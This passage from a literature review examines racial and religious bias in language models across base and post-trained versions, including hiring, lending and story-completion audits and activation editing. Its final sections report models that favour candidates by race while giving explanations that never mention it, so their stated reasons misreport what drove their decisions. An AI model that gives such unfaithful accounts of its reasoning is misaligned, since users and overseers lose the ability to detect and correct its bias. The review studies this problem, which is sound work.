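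Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, and $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two answers. The chat model and the base model hardly differed in the early layers, but by the last layer the push towards the Black candidate was 0.44 higher in the chat model. Race therefore affects the decision late in the computation. However, at the last layer this quantity is nearly the same as the model's preference between the answers, so it mostly repeats the hiring result. It would also rise in a model that had simply become more decisive.

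### A second comparison, using names

Wang and colleagues' resumes stated each candidate's race. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) instead indicated race with names from Kline and colleagues' lists. They compared base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. For each of 76 occupations, they generated ten job vacancies with two candidates each, then varied the race, gender and age of one candidate. Each model made every choice 20 times, half of them with the candidates in reverse order, for a total of 121,600 choices per model.

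On average, post-training raised the callback rate of Black candidates relative to white ones by about 1.5 percentage points. This is close to the change in Wang and colleagues' study, where the Black candidate's chance in an even contest rose by 1.9 points. But almost all of the increase in callback rate came from two models. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 favoured white candidates by 7.1 points, and post-training reduced this to 0.2. IBM's Granite 4 went from favouring white candidates by 6.5 points to favouring Black candidates by 1.0. Together, these changes of 6.9 and 7.5 points contribute 1.4 points to the average across ten models. Bone and colleagues found that the average change was nearly zero when those two models were excluded.

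The study therefore supports half of the usual explanation, and only for a minority of models. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 learned a prejudice against Black names in pretraining, and post-training removed it but went little further, leaving both models close to neutral. Wang and colleagues tested no base models from either family, which may be why they found no preference for white candidates.

Bone and colleagues' results also support the idea that post-training mainly makes models' decisions depend more on resumes. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% after post-training. Race, gender and age together explained 1.5% before and 1.6% after. Post-training had a more consistent effect on age than on race, moving eight of the ten models against older applicants. If it had moved models towards Black applicants just as reliably, a test this large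 should have detected that shift in more than two of the ten.

The studies' results might differ partly because they used different kinds of cue. Post-training could make models react strongly when race is stated, as it was in Wang and colleagues' study, and much less when a name implies it. Tamkin and colleagues saw this pattern in Claude 2, but no one has compared both cues in the same set of base and chat models.

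### Stereotypes that form early

Yahia and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about post-training. They tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and found that stereotypes form early and then hardly change. They conclude that developers who want to remove bias need to act during pretraining.

Most of their evidence comes from stereotype benchmarks. The table shows the CrowS-Pairs scores of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. As before, 50% means no overall lean.

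| Point in training | Race | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Pretraining, step 10,000 | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| After preference training | 56.3% | 59.9% |
| Finished chat model | 56.3% | 59.7% |

Most of the rise happened in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model was also quickly getting better at predicting ordinary text. To test their conjecture that stereotypes come from frequent word pairings, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the pairings in each benchmark sentence appeared in the training data. The model was more likely to prefer the stereotyped pairing when it was more common in that data. This relationship appeared within the first few thousand training steps and remained after post-training.

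Post-training barely changed the score across all groups, but the race score fell by 3.7 percentage points. That removed more than a third of the model's lean towards racial stereotypes, and nearly all of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning. The change amounts to only 19 of the 508 sentence pairs about race, so it may be partly chance. But on StereoSet, the models' preference for racial stereotypes also fell slightly after post-training in all three families that Yahia and colleagues compared (OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2). Their evidence suggests that post-training weakens racial stereotypes a little and leaves most of them in place.

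They also tested whether the stereotypes work in the same way inside the base and chat models. They first scrambled the word for the group, such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy or diligent Italians, so that the model lost most of its preference for the stereotype. They then restored one set of activations to its original value and measured how much of the preference returned:

$$\frac{\text{preference after restoring} - \text{preference when scrambled}}{\text{original preference} - \text{preference when scrambled}}.$$

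A result of 1 means that the whole preference came back, and 0 means that none did. Some tests put a base model's activations into its chat version, or the reverse, and these restored the preference about as well as the model's own activations did. The chat model can evidently still use the base model's representation of the stereotype, so post-training did not replace it with something else.

The models in this part of the study had only about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and no model in the wider study had more than 13 billion. Post-training could affect larger models differently, as it did in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment.

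### Associations and decisions

Wang and colleagues saw the effect of race on decisions grow fivefold, while Yahia and colleagues saw almost no change in associations. These findings may be compatible, because post-training mostly adjusts the model's replies. A benchmark like CrowS-Pairs contains no replies, so it might not detect a change in the model's decisions.

The scores also respond differently when a model's preferences become stronger. If post-training made every preference four times as strong, the CrowS-Pairs score would stay the same, because it doesn't measure the strength of preferences, while the weights in Wang and colleagues' analysis would quadruple. The same change could therefore produce no difference in one study and a large increase in the other.

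Evidence from inside chat models confirms that a model's associations can differ from its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, searched three small chat models for a representation of expertise. They averaged the activations produced by sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences from beginners, and used the difference as a direction representing expertise. When they pushed Gemma 2 2B's activations in this direction as it judged applicants for a computing job, its hiring rate rose from 50% to 75%. Pushing them in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 25%.

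The researchers then measured how far a person's stated group moved the activations along the same direction. Gemma 2 9B, for example, represented Black, Hispanic and low-income users as relatively expert. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender in any of the three models. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. Their evidence is weaker for race than for income, because they report in a caption that they found no significant differences between racial groups or between men and women. The hiring test used 111 resumes, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points. The hidden association in Gemma 2 9B also favoured Black users, so it was not a concealed prejudice against them.

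In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for the individual neurons behind stereotyped answers in three chat models. They raised each neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal level and added up how much this widened the gap between the stereotyped answer and the alternative. They then switched off the neurons with the largest effects and retested the models on ambiguous BBQ questions in four languages. The bias score fell by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B. Most of the neurons they switched off were in the deepest layers.

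These results show that some stereotypes remain active after post-training and that, at least in Llama, a limited set of neurons accounts for much of their effect. They provide little evidence about how post-training changes racial bias, because Gamboa and colleagues covered nationality, religion and five other characteristics but not race, and neither they nor Fuentes and Mueller tested a base model. The same neurons might have had as much influence before post-training, or much more.

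### An experiment that could settle it

The main open question is whether post-training teaches models to favour Black candidates or only makes them respond more strongly to everything in a resume. Researchers could test this without any new training. They could show a base model several worked examples of hiring decisions in which every candidate belonged to the same group, until it weighed qualifications about as heavily as its chat version does, and then vary the candidates' race. If the base model now favoured Black candidates as much as the chat model does, a stronger response to the whole resume would explain most of the effect. If it treated Black and white candidates equally or favoured white candidates, post-training must have changed how the model treats race.

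The test should also include irrelevant details, such as a hobby or a neighbourhood. If post-training increased the effect of these details as much as the effect of race, that would again suggest a general change. Researchers should record the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, and use both names and stated race. They should also give the same models a stereotype benchmark, so that they can compare associations with decisions.

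To find out which stage of training is responsible, researchers could repeat the test on every checkpoint the Allen Institute released for Olmo 3. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak used this design for gender in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026). They tested the 7B model as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. They also counted how often the fine-tuning data linked each of 15 occupations with men or women, to check whether the model had learned its associations from that data.

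The effect of a post-training stage may depend more on its data than on the type of stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options through two versions of Olmo 3. In the ordinary chat version, the preference hardly changed during supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during preference training. The reasoning version went through the same stages, but its preference stayed near the base model's level throughout. This is probably because the chat version was trained on comparisons between replies to users, while the reasoning version was trained on comparisons between a strong model's reasoning and a weak one's. A racial preference could depend on the training data in the same way.

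Only retraining would establish that the data is the cause. Researchers could run the full post-training twice from the same Olmo 3 base model, once with the safety conversations that mention race and once with other safety conversations in their place. The two models should end up giving qualifications about the same weight. If the model trained without the conversations about race no longer favoured Black candidates, those conversations would be responsible. If it still favoured them, the cause would have to be something more general, such as a tendency to help anyone the prompt presents as disadvantaged, or a preference already in the base model.

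## Does religious bias follow the same course as racial bias?

Researchers have tested models for religious bias much less often than for racial bias. Ghosh and Wilson, in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias from ten years of research at four leading venues. Of these, 151 covered gender, 57 race or ethnicity, and 36 religion. Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026), in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, reviewed more than 12,000 papers. Only 0.2%, about 24 papers, addressed religious bias, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*. Ghosh and Wilson found more papers on religion in a far smaller set, so the two reviews must have counted differently. Ghosh and Wilson probably included papers that test religion as one characteristic among several.

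The best-documented case is the association between Muslims and violence, which researchers followed through three generations of OpenAI's models from 2020 to 2023.

### Violence in GPT-3's stories about Muslims

Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for religious associations as well as racial ones. They generated text about atheism and five religions, and found that "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with the others. Ordinary religious words such as "Ramadan" and "mosque" also appeared more often with Islam.

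Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the link between Muslims and violence by having GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a", which sound like the start of a joke, 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained a word such as "shooting", "bomb" or "kill", and 66 of the 100 did. With "Christians" instead, the rate was about 15%. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, give a range of 5% to 15% for Christians, Jews, Buddhists and other groups.

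Counting keywords is a crude way to identify violence. The list included "shot", so GPT-3's story about ordering shots of vodka could count as violent. But such mistakes can happen with any religion, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points between Muslims and Christians. The weapons and settings also varied from one story to the next, so GPT-3 wasn't just repeating a few memorised headlines. Abid and colleagues got consistently violent continuations even when the prompt had the two Muslims walking into a mosque "to worship peacefully".

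GPT-3 showed the same association in analogies. It completed "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. It linked "Jewish" to "money" 5% of the time. No stereotype about any of the other five groups in the test came up as often as terrorism did for Muslims.

Abid and colleagues then tried to reduce the violence by putting a compliment before the prompt, as in "Muslims are hard-working. Two Muslims walked into a". Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent continuations fell from 66% to 46%. With the six most effective adjectives, it fell to 20% in a new set of 120 continuations, still higher than the rate for Christians without any compliment. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it changed the subject to money and expensive meals. The compliments therefore redirected the continuations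 without removing the model's association, and somebody would have to add one to every prompt.

This version of GPT-3 was a base model, so it must have learned the association in pretraining.

### The instruction-tuned version

OpenAI next trained GPT-3 on human ratings, partly to make it produce less toxic text. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on the resulting models, the Instruct series. They preregistered their experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. They compared Muslims, Christians and Hindus, first with the prompt "A Muslim walked into a" and then with the original wording about two people.

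They also defined violence more strictly. After a keyword search, they read the violent continuations and kept only those in which the person in the prompt clearly committed a violent crime. In 27% of the violent continuations someone else was the attacker, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. Abid and colleagues' 66% would presumably have been lower by this standard, but if the same shares of their violent continuations had been excluded, about 38% of GPT-3's stories about Muslims would still have counted as violent.

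The stricter count for the Instruct series was far lower. The table gives the number of violent continuations, with both versions of each prompt combined. The last column is based on the assumption that the researchers divided the continuations equally between the religions.

| Prompt | Muslim | Christian | Hindu | Continuations per religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion stated | 5 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
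| Common names | 18 | 8 | 4 | 160 |
| Celebrity names | 9 | 1 | 4 | 160 |

When the prompt stated the religion, only about 3% of the continuations about Muslims were violent. The bias had almost disappeared in percentage points, but this could be a floor effect, in which an outcome becomes so rare that differences between groups are hard to see. Suppose that training multiplied every group's rate of violence by the same small number $k$. If $p_M$ and $p_C$ are the original rates for Muslims and Christians, the new gap is

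$$k\,p_M - k\,p_C = k\,(p_M - p_C),$$

which shrinks along with $k$, although the ratio between the groups stays the same. If $k$ were one twentieth, GPT-3's original rates of 66% and 15% would fall to 3.3% and 0.75%. In 200 continuations each, that would produce about seven violent stories about Muslims and one or two about Christians. The actual counts of five and zero are close to this. They are therefore compatible with training that made the model much less violent in general and left its view of Muslims as it was.

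All five violent stories were about Muslims, which also fits that explanation. If each story had been equally likely to involve any of the three religions, the chance of this would have been 1 in 243. One story had Muslims attack a "Christian mosque", so the stereotype may have influenced the output more than coherence did.

Hemmatian and Varshney then replaced the stated religion with made-up names typical of each group. About 11% of the continuations for Muslim names were violent, compared with 5% for Christian names and 2.5% for Hindu names. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's training had mostly targeted direct links between a group and a stereotype, so the model could still connect a name with Islam and then write a stereotyped story. This resembles the covert bias that Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect.

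However, names also increased violence for the other religions, from none to eight violent stories for Christians and from none to four for Hindus. A full name followed by "walked into a" sounds less like a joke and more like a crime report, and several of the stories were written as news. Muslims accounted for all five violent stories when the prompt stated the religion, and for 18 of 30 when it used common names. The names therefore made the bias easier to detect, but there is no sign that they made it stronger relative to the other groups. The difference between 18 and 8 is only about twice its standard error, so the comparison with Christian names alone is fairly uncertain.

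The topics of the stories are clearer evidence of a stereotype than the totals. Armed robbery was about equally common for all three religions, with four stories about Muslims and three each about Christians and Hindus. Terrorism appeared in 13 stories and bombs in eight, all about Muslims.

Hemmatian and Varshney also tried the names of male celebrities known for peaceful work, to see whether facts about a person would displace the stereotype. The model's output contained less violence than it did with common names, and it sometimes described the person's real career. But in one story, a well-known journalist carried a bomb into a hospital. This suggests that a resume full of individual detail might weaken a stereotype about an applicant without reliably removing it.

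### Stronger associations in ChatGPT

Open bias did not fall with every round of training. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that when the prompt stated the religion, ChatGPT's bias against Muslims was many times stronger than in the earlier Instruct model, though still weaker than in the original GPT-3. The paper used the stricter definition of violence, which accounts for part of the difference from GPT-3.

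When prompts used names, ChatGPT wrote violent stories about as often as the Instruct series had. The paper's abstract describes ChatGPT's bias as many times stronger "regardless of prompt format", but the results support this only for prompts that stated the religion. Hemmatian and colleagues concluded that further development had undone much of the earlier improvement.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training hides prejudice by teaching models to be careful when a prompt names a group. The Instruct series fits that view, but in ChatGPT the increase appeared when the prompt stated the religion. The result also shows that a later model is not always less biased than an earlier one. OpenAI has not published enough about ChatGPT's training to establish which change caused the increase.

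### From stories to loans

The evidence on more recent models mostly comes from different tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 loan applications to test whether a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed models' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The reasons stated in its responses included religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

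This finding is less specific than the work on Muslims and violence. The researchers grouped the minority religions together, and their published example is a Hindu applicant, so the result does not show how Claude treated Muslims in particular. They were looking for influences that models leave out of their explanations, and the other six models mentioned religion too often to qualify. The researchers do not report how much religion affected those models' decisions or in which direction.

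Arcuschin and colleagues also adapted the 2023 study of Muslims and violence, comparing stated religion with names. They used loan applications instead of stories and tested GPT-3.5. The table lists the differences they counted as significant.

| Cue | Favoured group | Compared with | Gap in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion stated | Muslim | Jewish | 5.7 points |
| Religion stated | Muslim | Buddhist | 4.2 points |
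| Name | Buddhist | Hindu | 4.8 points |
| Name | Buddhist | Christian | 4.6 points |
| Name | Muslim | Christian | 3.5 points |
| Name | Buddhist | Muslim | 3.2 points |
| Name | Muslim | Hindu | 3.0 points |

GPT-3.5 favoured Muslims in four of the five comparisons that included them. In the fifth, with Buddhists, Muslims did better when the application stated the religion but worse when a name implied it. Names that suggest a religion usually suggest an ethnicity too, so the model may have been responding to Asian names rather than to Buddhism. In a separate test of the same model, Asian names had a 3.3-point advantage over European ones.

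That separate test adapted a study of imagined debates between people of different groups. When applications were in English and stated the applicant's religion, GPT-3.5's approval rate for Muslims was 4.2 points higher than for Jews and 3.2 points higher than for Christians. The advantage over Jews appeared in both tests. Applications in Arabic and Russian showed no significant differences by religion, so the preference may depend on the application's language.

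The apparent shift from prejudice against Muslims in 2020 to a preference for them a few years later resembles the one Gao and colleagues describe for race, but it could come from the change of task rather than any change in the models over time. ChatGPT ran largely on GPT-3.5 in 2023, so closely related models probably wrote stories about Muslim terrorists and also gave Muslims an advantage in loan decisions.

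The results on race are similarly split. The models in Törnberg's study favoured people with Black names for jobs but rated them lower on character. The split on religion may arise partly because a loan application gives a model an income and debts to base its answer on, while a half-finished sentence about two Muslims leaves the model to make up the details.

The evidence for a change over time is much stronger for race than for religion. Gao and colleagues gave old and new models the same 24,024 pairs of applications, while Hemmatian and Varshney's first paper is based on 49 violent stories. The simplest test of whether religion followed the same course would be to give old and new models the same loan applications and repeat the story test on current models. Wang and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models could also include religion. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know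 whether post-training created the preference for minority religions or whether base models already had it.

### Christians, Jews, Hindus and the non-religious

Other recent tests cover more religions, but few of them involve decisions about people. Israelsen and colleagues tested how 20 models responded to a user who was thinking of changing religion, having belonged to one group for life and now feeling "drawn toward" another. They used every ordered pair of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 182 prompts for each model. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 responses.

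For each religion $r$, the researchers compared the average encouragement to join, $J_r$, with the average encouragement to leave, $L_r$:

$$\Delta_r = J_r - L_r.$$

A positive value means that the models encouraged people to join a group more than to leave it. Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs had the highest values, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics had the lowest. Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists were close to zero on average. The models therefore did not, on average, discourage people from joining Islam, which one would expect them to do if they still associated it with violence strongly enough to affect their advice.

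However, the models varied widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured Buddhism, while four models, including Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, strongly disfavoured it. Israelsen and colleagues think post-training is partly responsible, because they would otherwise expect models trained on broadly similar text to agree more. This is plausible, but they tested no base models.

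It is also unclear how much of this is prejudice. A model's warning against joining the Jehovah's Witnesses may reflect former members' reports about how hard it is to leave. Some religions seldom accept converts, so cautious advice about joining one could be accurate. Race has no close parallel, because people don't ask chatbots whether to change race. The researchers therefore describe their results as asymmetries and leave open whether they are bias.

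*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difficulty in financial advice. It simulated 432 conversations between advisers and clients who were Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok giving advice on shares, a house or life insurance. The researchers counted 82% to 88% of the responses as biased, mainly for religious language or appeals. When adviser and client shared a religion, the advice nearly always mentioned it. Even non-religious clients often received advice based on the adviser's faith.

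Khan and colleagues measured how the models worded the advice, not whether some clients got better recommendations. Some religious references may be useful, since many Muslims avoid paying or receiving interest and would want an adviser to consider this. An appeal to Christian duty in advice to a non-religious client is harder to justify. However, the prompts stated the adviser's religion, which could have led the models to treat it as relevant.

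Results also differ for non-religious people. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) compared text that models generated for different groups in tasks such as debates, and found that the models generally treated atheists most favourably. Hindus did worst in one small Llama model, and both Christians and Hindus were at a marked disadvantage in one kind of debate. Yet Israelsen and colleagues found that models were about twice as likely to encourage a user to leave atheism as to leave Catholicism. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because winning an argument on behalf of atheists is a different task from advising an atheist who feels drawn to a religion.

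Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same biases in loan decisions by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and found no significant effect of religion. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because they corrected for 281 tests, which set a very strict threshold. Some estimates were as large as 5.6 percentage points against Christians, bigger than the gap they found in Claude Sonnet 4, but were too uncertain to meet that threshold.

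Much of the work on Jewish people examines what models write about them. ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), a press release from an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes problems in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The group's later index tested how well six models identify and counter antisemitic and extremist material. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, according to Australian Jewish News' *New ADL study on LLMs*. A model that rejects every antisemitic conspiracy theory could still turn down Jewish loan applicants more often. The GPT-3.5 loan tests found lower approval rates for Jewish applicants than for Muslim ones, but they are too limited to show how current models behave.

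### Religion in hiring

Human employers discriminate against Arab applicants and against people from countries with large Muslim populations, according to research cited by Keita and colleagues. They note that studies of language models in hiring seldom include either group. Their own study included an Arab version of each resume, which had an Arab name and listed affiliations and a language. Four models nearly always recognised these applicants as Arab. The study's salary estimates do not show whom a model would interview. The affiliations also differed between groups, so they might have caused any gap in the estimates.

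Törnberg's biographies are closer to a hiring decision, and in them an Arab name helped even more than a Black name. If models treat an Arab name as a sign that someone is Muslim, this result suggests that simple hiring tests may favour Muslims as well. But many Arab Americans are Christian and most of the world's Muslims are not Arab, so varying names cannot replace a test that varies religion itself. Such a test could compare resumes that list the same volunteer duties at a mosque, a church, a synagogue or a secular charity.

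*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test that would fill much of this gap. The test uses matched prompts about Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular people, and covers hiring and lending as well as sentence completion. However, the numbers in the results table are "illustrative placeholders", according to its caption, and fuller results are due in the final paper. *MIRAGE*'s claims about bias in six chat models therefore cannot count as evidence in either direction.

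## Do simple tests predict what happens in realistic hiring?

Most hiring audits give a model a resume, a job title and little else. An employer's prompt would probably also include a description of the company, a warning against discrimination and perhaps a limit on how many people to interview. If those additions change how the model responds to race, a small racial gap in an audit with a short prompt is little evidence that the gap would be small in real hiring.

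### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on eight chat models. They used up to 120 information technology resumes from the collection that Veldanda and colleagues had used. They made versions of each resume with Black and white names for both men and women, with matching pronouns, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, another was a warning that Tamkin and colleagues had found effective, a third was a request to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest was a short essay that rejected favouring candidates of any race.

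In the realistic version, the researchers added that Meta was hiring for mid-level technology jobs in three cities and included text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows results averaged over the four instructions, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Interviewed, plain prompt | Gap, plain prompt | Interviewed, Meta prompt | Gap, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
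| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | Black, 1.9 | 40% | Black, 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | white, 0.7 | 53% | Black, 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | Black, 1.1 | 68% | Black, 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | Black, 0.5 | 49% | Black, 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | Black, 1.1 | 59% | Black, 6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | Black, 0.5 | 83% | Black, 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | Black, 0.5 | 80% | Black, 2.1 |

With Meta's description, all seven models favoured Black candidates, by 2 to 12 points. They also favoured women, though usually by less. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

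None of the instructions prevented this. Tamkin and colleagues' warning forbids both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups, yet gaps of 1.8 to 10.8 points remained. The essay is even more explicit, but its average gap of 8.4 points was the largest of the four. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure with Japanese resumes, where five models still favoured women after being told to ignore names and gender.

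Part of the increase has a simple explanation. The models turned down far more people when the prompt described Meta, so more resumes were close enough to the borderline for a name to matter. If a Black name raises the log odds of an interview by a small fixed amount $\beta$, the gap is roughly

$$\beta \, p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of candidates interviewed. For Mistral, $p(1-p)$ rose from 0.11 to 0.24, which would increase a gap of 1.9 points to about 4. The actual gap was 11.6, so the name itself must have counted for more.

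The gaps shrank when the prompt asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. GPT-4o's still averaged almost 4 points, though Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps as eliminated. When the researchers added a rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gaps grew again, to about 5 to 8 points. Under this rule and one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones, a gap of about six points that made Black candidates twice as likely to get an interview.

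The praise for varied backgrounds in Meta's description might have led the models to prefer minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the section on that subject, and the gaps stayed about the same size. This does not fully rule out the explanation, because the remaining text still listed "Serve everyone" among Meta's principles, and the General Motors and Palantir texts also include statements welcoming diverse views or backgrounds.

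Every realistic prompt in the study includes an anti-bias instruction, so the instructions could be part of the cause. Ganguli and colleagues' largest model favoured Black law students only when the prompt told it to ignore race. The study's margins of error are also too narrow, because the researchers treated the runs with the four instructions as independent even though they used the same resumes. The true margins could be up to twice as wide. The largest gaps would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but Gemma 2's might not be.

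### A college in place of a name

Employers sometimes hide applicants' names to prevent discrimination. To test whether this would work, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory, where most students are white, to signal a white one. When the prompt included Meta's description, the four downloadable models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by about 2 to 8 points.

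A college signals more than race, however. These four may also differ in prestige and academic focus, and Morehouse is a men's college. The researchers tried to limit these differences by choosing colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The gap nearly disappeared when they edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using entirely different text. This is their best evidence that the models were responding to race.

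### Editing the activations

The edit has four steps. Karvonen and Marks first ran each model on Tamkin and colleagues' decision prompts and averaged the activations at every layer, separately for prompts about white people ($\mathbf{r}_W$) and Black people ($\mathbf{r}_B$).

They then subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the difference by how much that activation normally varies, so that a few large activations would not dominate. Scaling the result to length one gives a direction, $\mathbf{u}$, along which the two groups' activations differ. The position of any activation vector $\mathbf{v}$ along this direction is $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{u}$.

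The third step is to find the midpoint between the groups:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{r}_W \cdot \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{r}_B \cdot \mathbf{u}\right).$$

Finally, as the model processes a resume, the edit moves every activation vector to that midpoint:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

If the white average is at 3 and the Black average at 1, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8. Since $\mathbf{u}$ has length one, $\mathbf{v}' \cdot \mathbf{u} = b$ whatever the original position was, so the direction no longer carries information about race. The components of the activation at right angles to it stay the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer and every token, and did the same for gender. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

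The next table shows the effect with Meta's description in the prompt. The last column gives the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Black, 11.6 | white, 0.6 | 40% | 33% | 0.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | Black, 10.3 | Black, 0.2 | 53% | 67% | 3.7 points |
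| Gemma 3 27B | Black, 3.8 | Black, 0.5 | 83% | 87% | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Black, 2.1 | white, 0.5 | 80% | 79% | 0.5 points |

The edit worked much better than any of the instructions. Averaged over the four instructions, it kept bias below 2.5%. Karvonen and Marks write that it always did, but with one instruction in the college test, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured candidates from the white colleges by 4.5 points.

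The change in Gemma 3 12B's interview rate is a more serious side effect. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black ones. If the edit had only removed the effect of race, both rates should have ended up between those figures. Instead both rose to 67%, so the edit also made the model more lenient. In Mistral, nearly all of the change was in the rate for Black candidates, which fell from 46% to about a third, already the rate for white candidates. Neither the interview rates nor MMLU measures whether the edited models still recognise the better applicant.

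The method also requires access to a model's activations, which an employer has with a downloaded model but generally not with a commercial one such as GPT-4o or Claude.

### Reasons that leave out race

An employer may not be able to detect bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks looked at tests where the decisions showed a significant gap. They searched the explanations for references to race or gender, had GPT-4o check them as well, and found none. They then examined the longer reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 produces before answering, using 63 resumes for which a different name had changed the decision. None of that reasoning acknowledged race or gender either.

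In one pair, the same military technology specialist's resume appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model gave opposite recommendations, each with an explanation that looks reasonable on its own. It recommended interviewing Williams on the grounds that her core skills would transfer to a technology company, and rejecting Baker on the grounds that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

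Some of the 63 changes may have been random, but chance alone would not explain why Black candidates' interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors that a model acts on but does not mention. A second language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers. It then writes instructions for emphasizing or removing each detail, and software uses these to produce two versions of many applications. The tested model judges both versions and explains its decisions.

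Another language model checks whether the explanations cite the detail as a reason. The search drops the detail if they do so in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For the remaining details, the search compares the decisions using McNemar's test, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. It stops testing a detail early if the detail already has a clear effect or is very unlikely to show one, and it corrects for the number of details tested.

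To check the method, the researchers told a model to favour certain applicants. The search found 34 of the 40 preferences they told the model to hide, and correctly dropped all 40 they told it to state openly.

The hiring test used 1,336 resumes and one software engineering job. Five of the seven models favoured candidates with Black names, usually without citing race. The search often produced several versions of the race test, so some models have a range of results.

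| Model | Gap favouring Black candidates, race seldom cited |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 3.5 to 5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 to 3.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.7 to 3.1 points |

The search dropped race for Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the models cited it too often, so the lack of a figure for them is not evidence that they treat applicants of different races equally. The method also uses a language model to alter the applications, and that model can change more than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed details, but some faulty ones may have passed.

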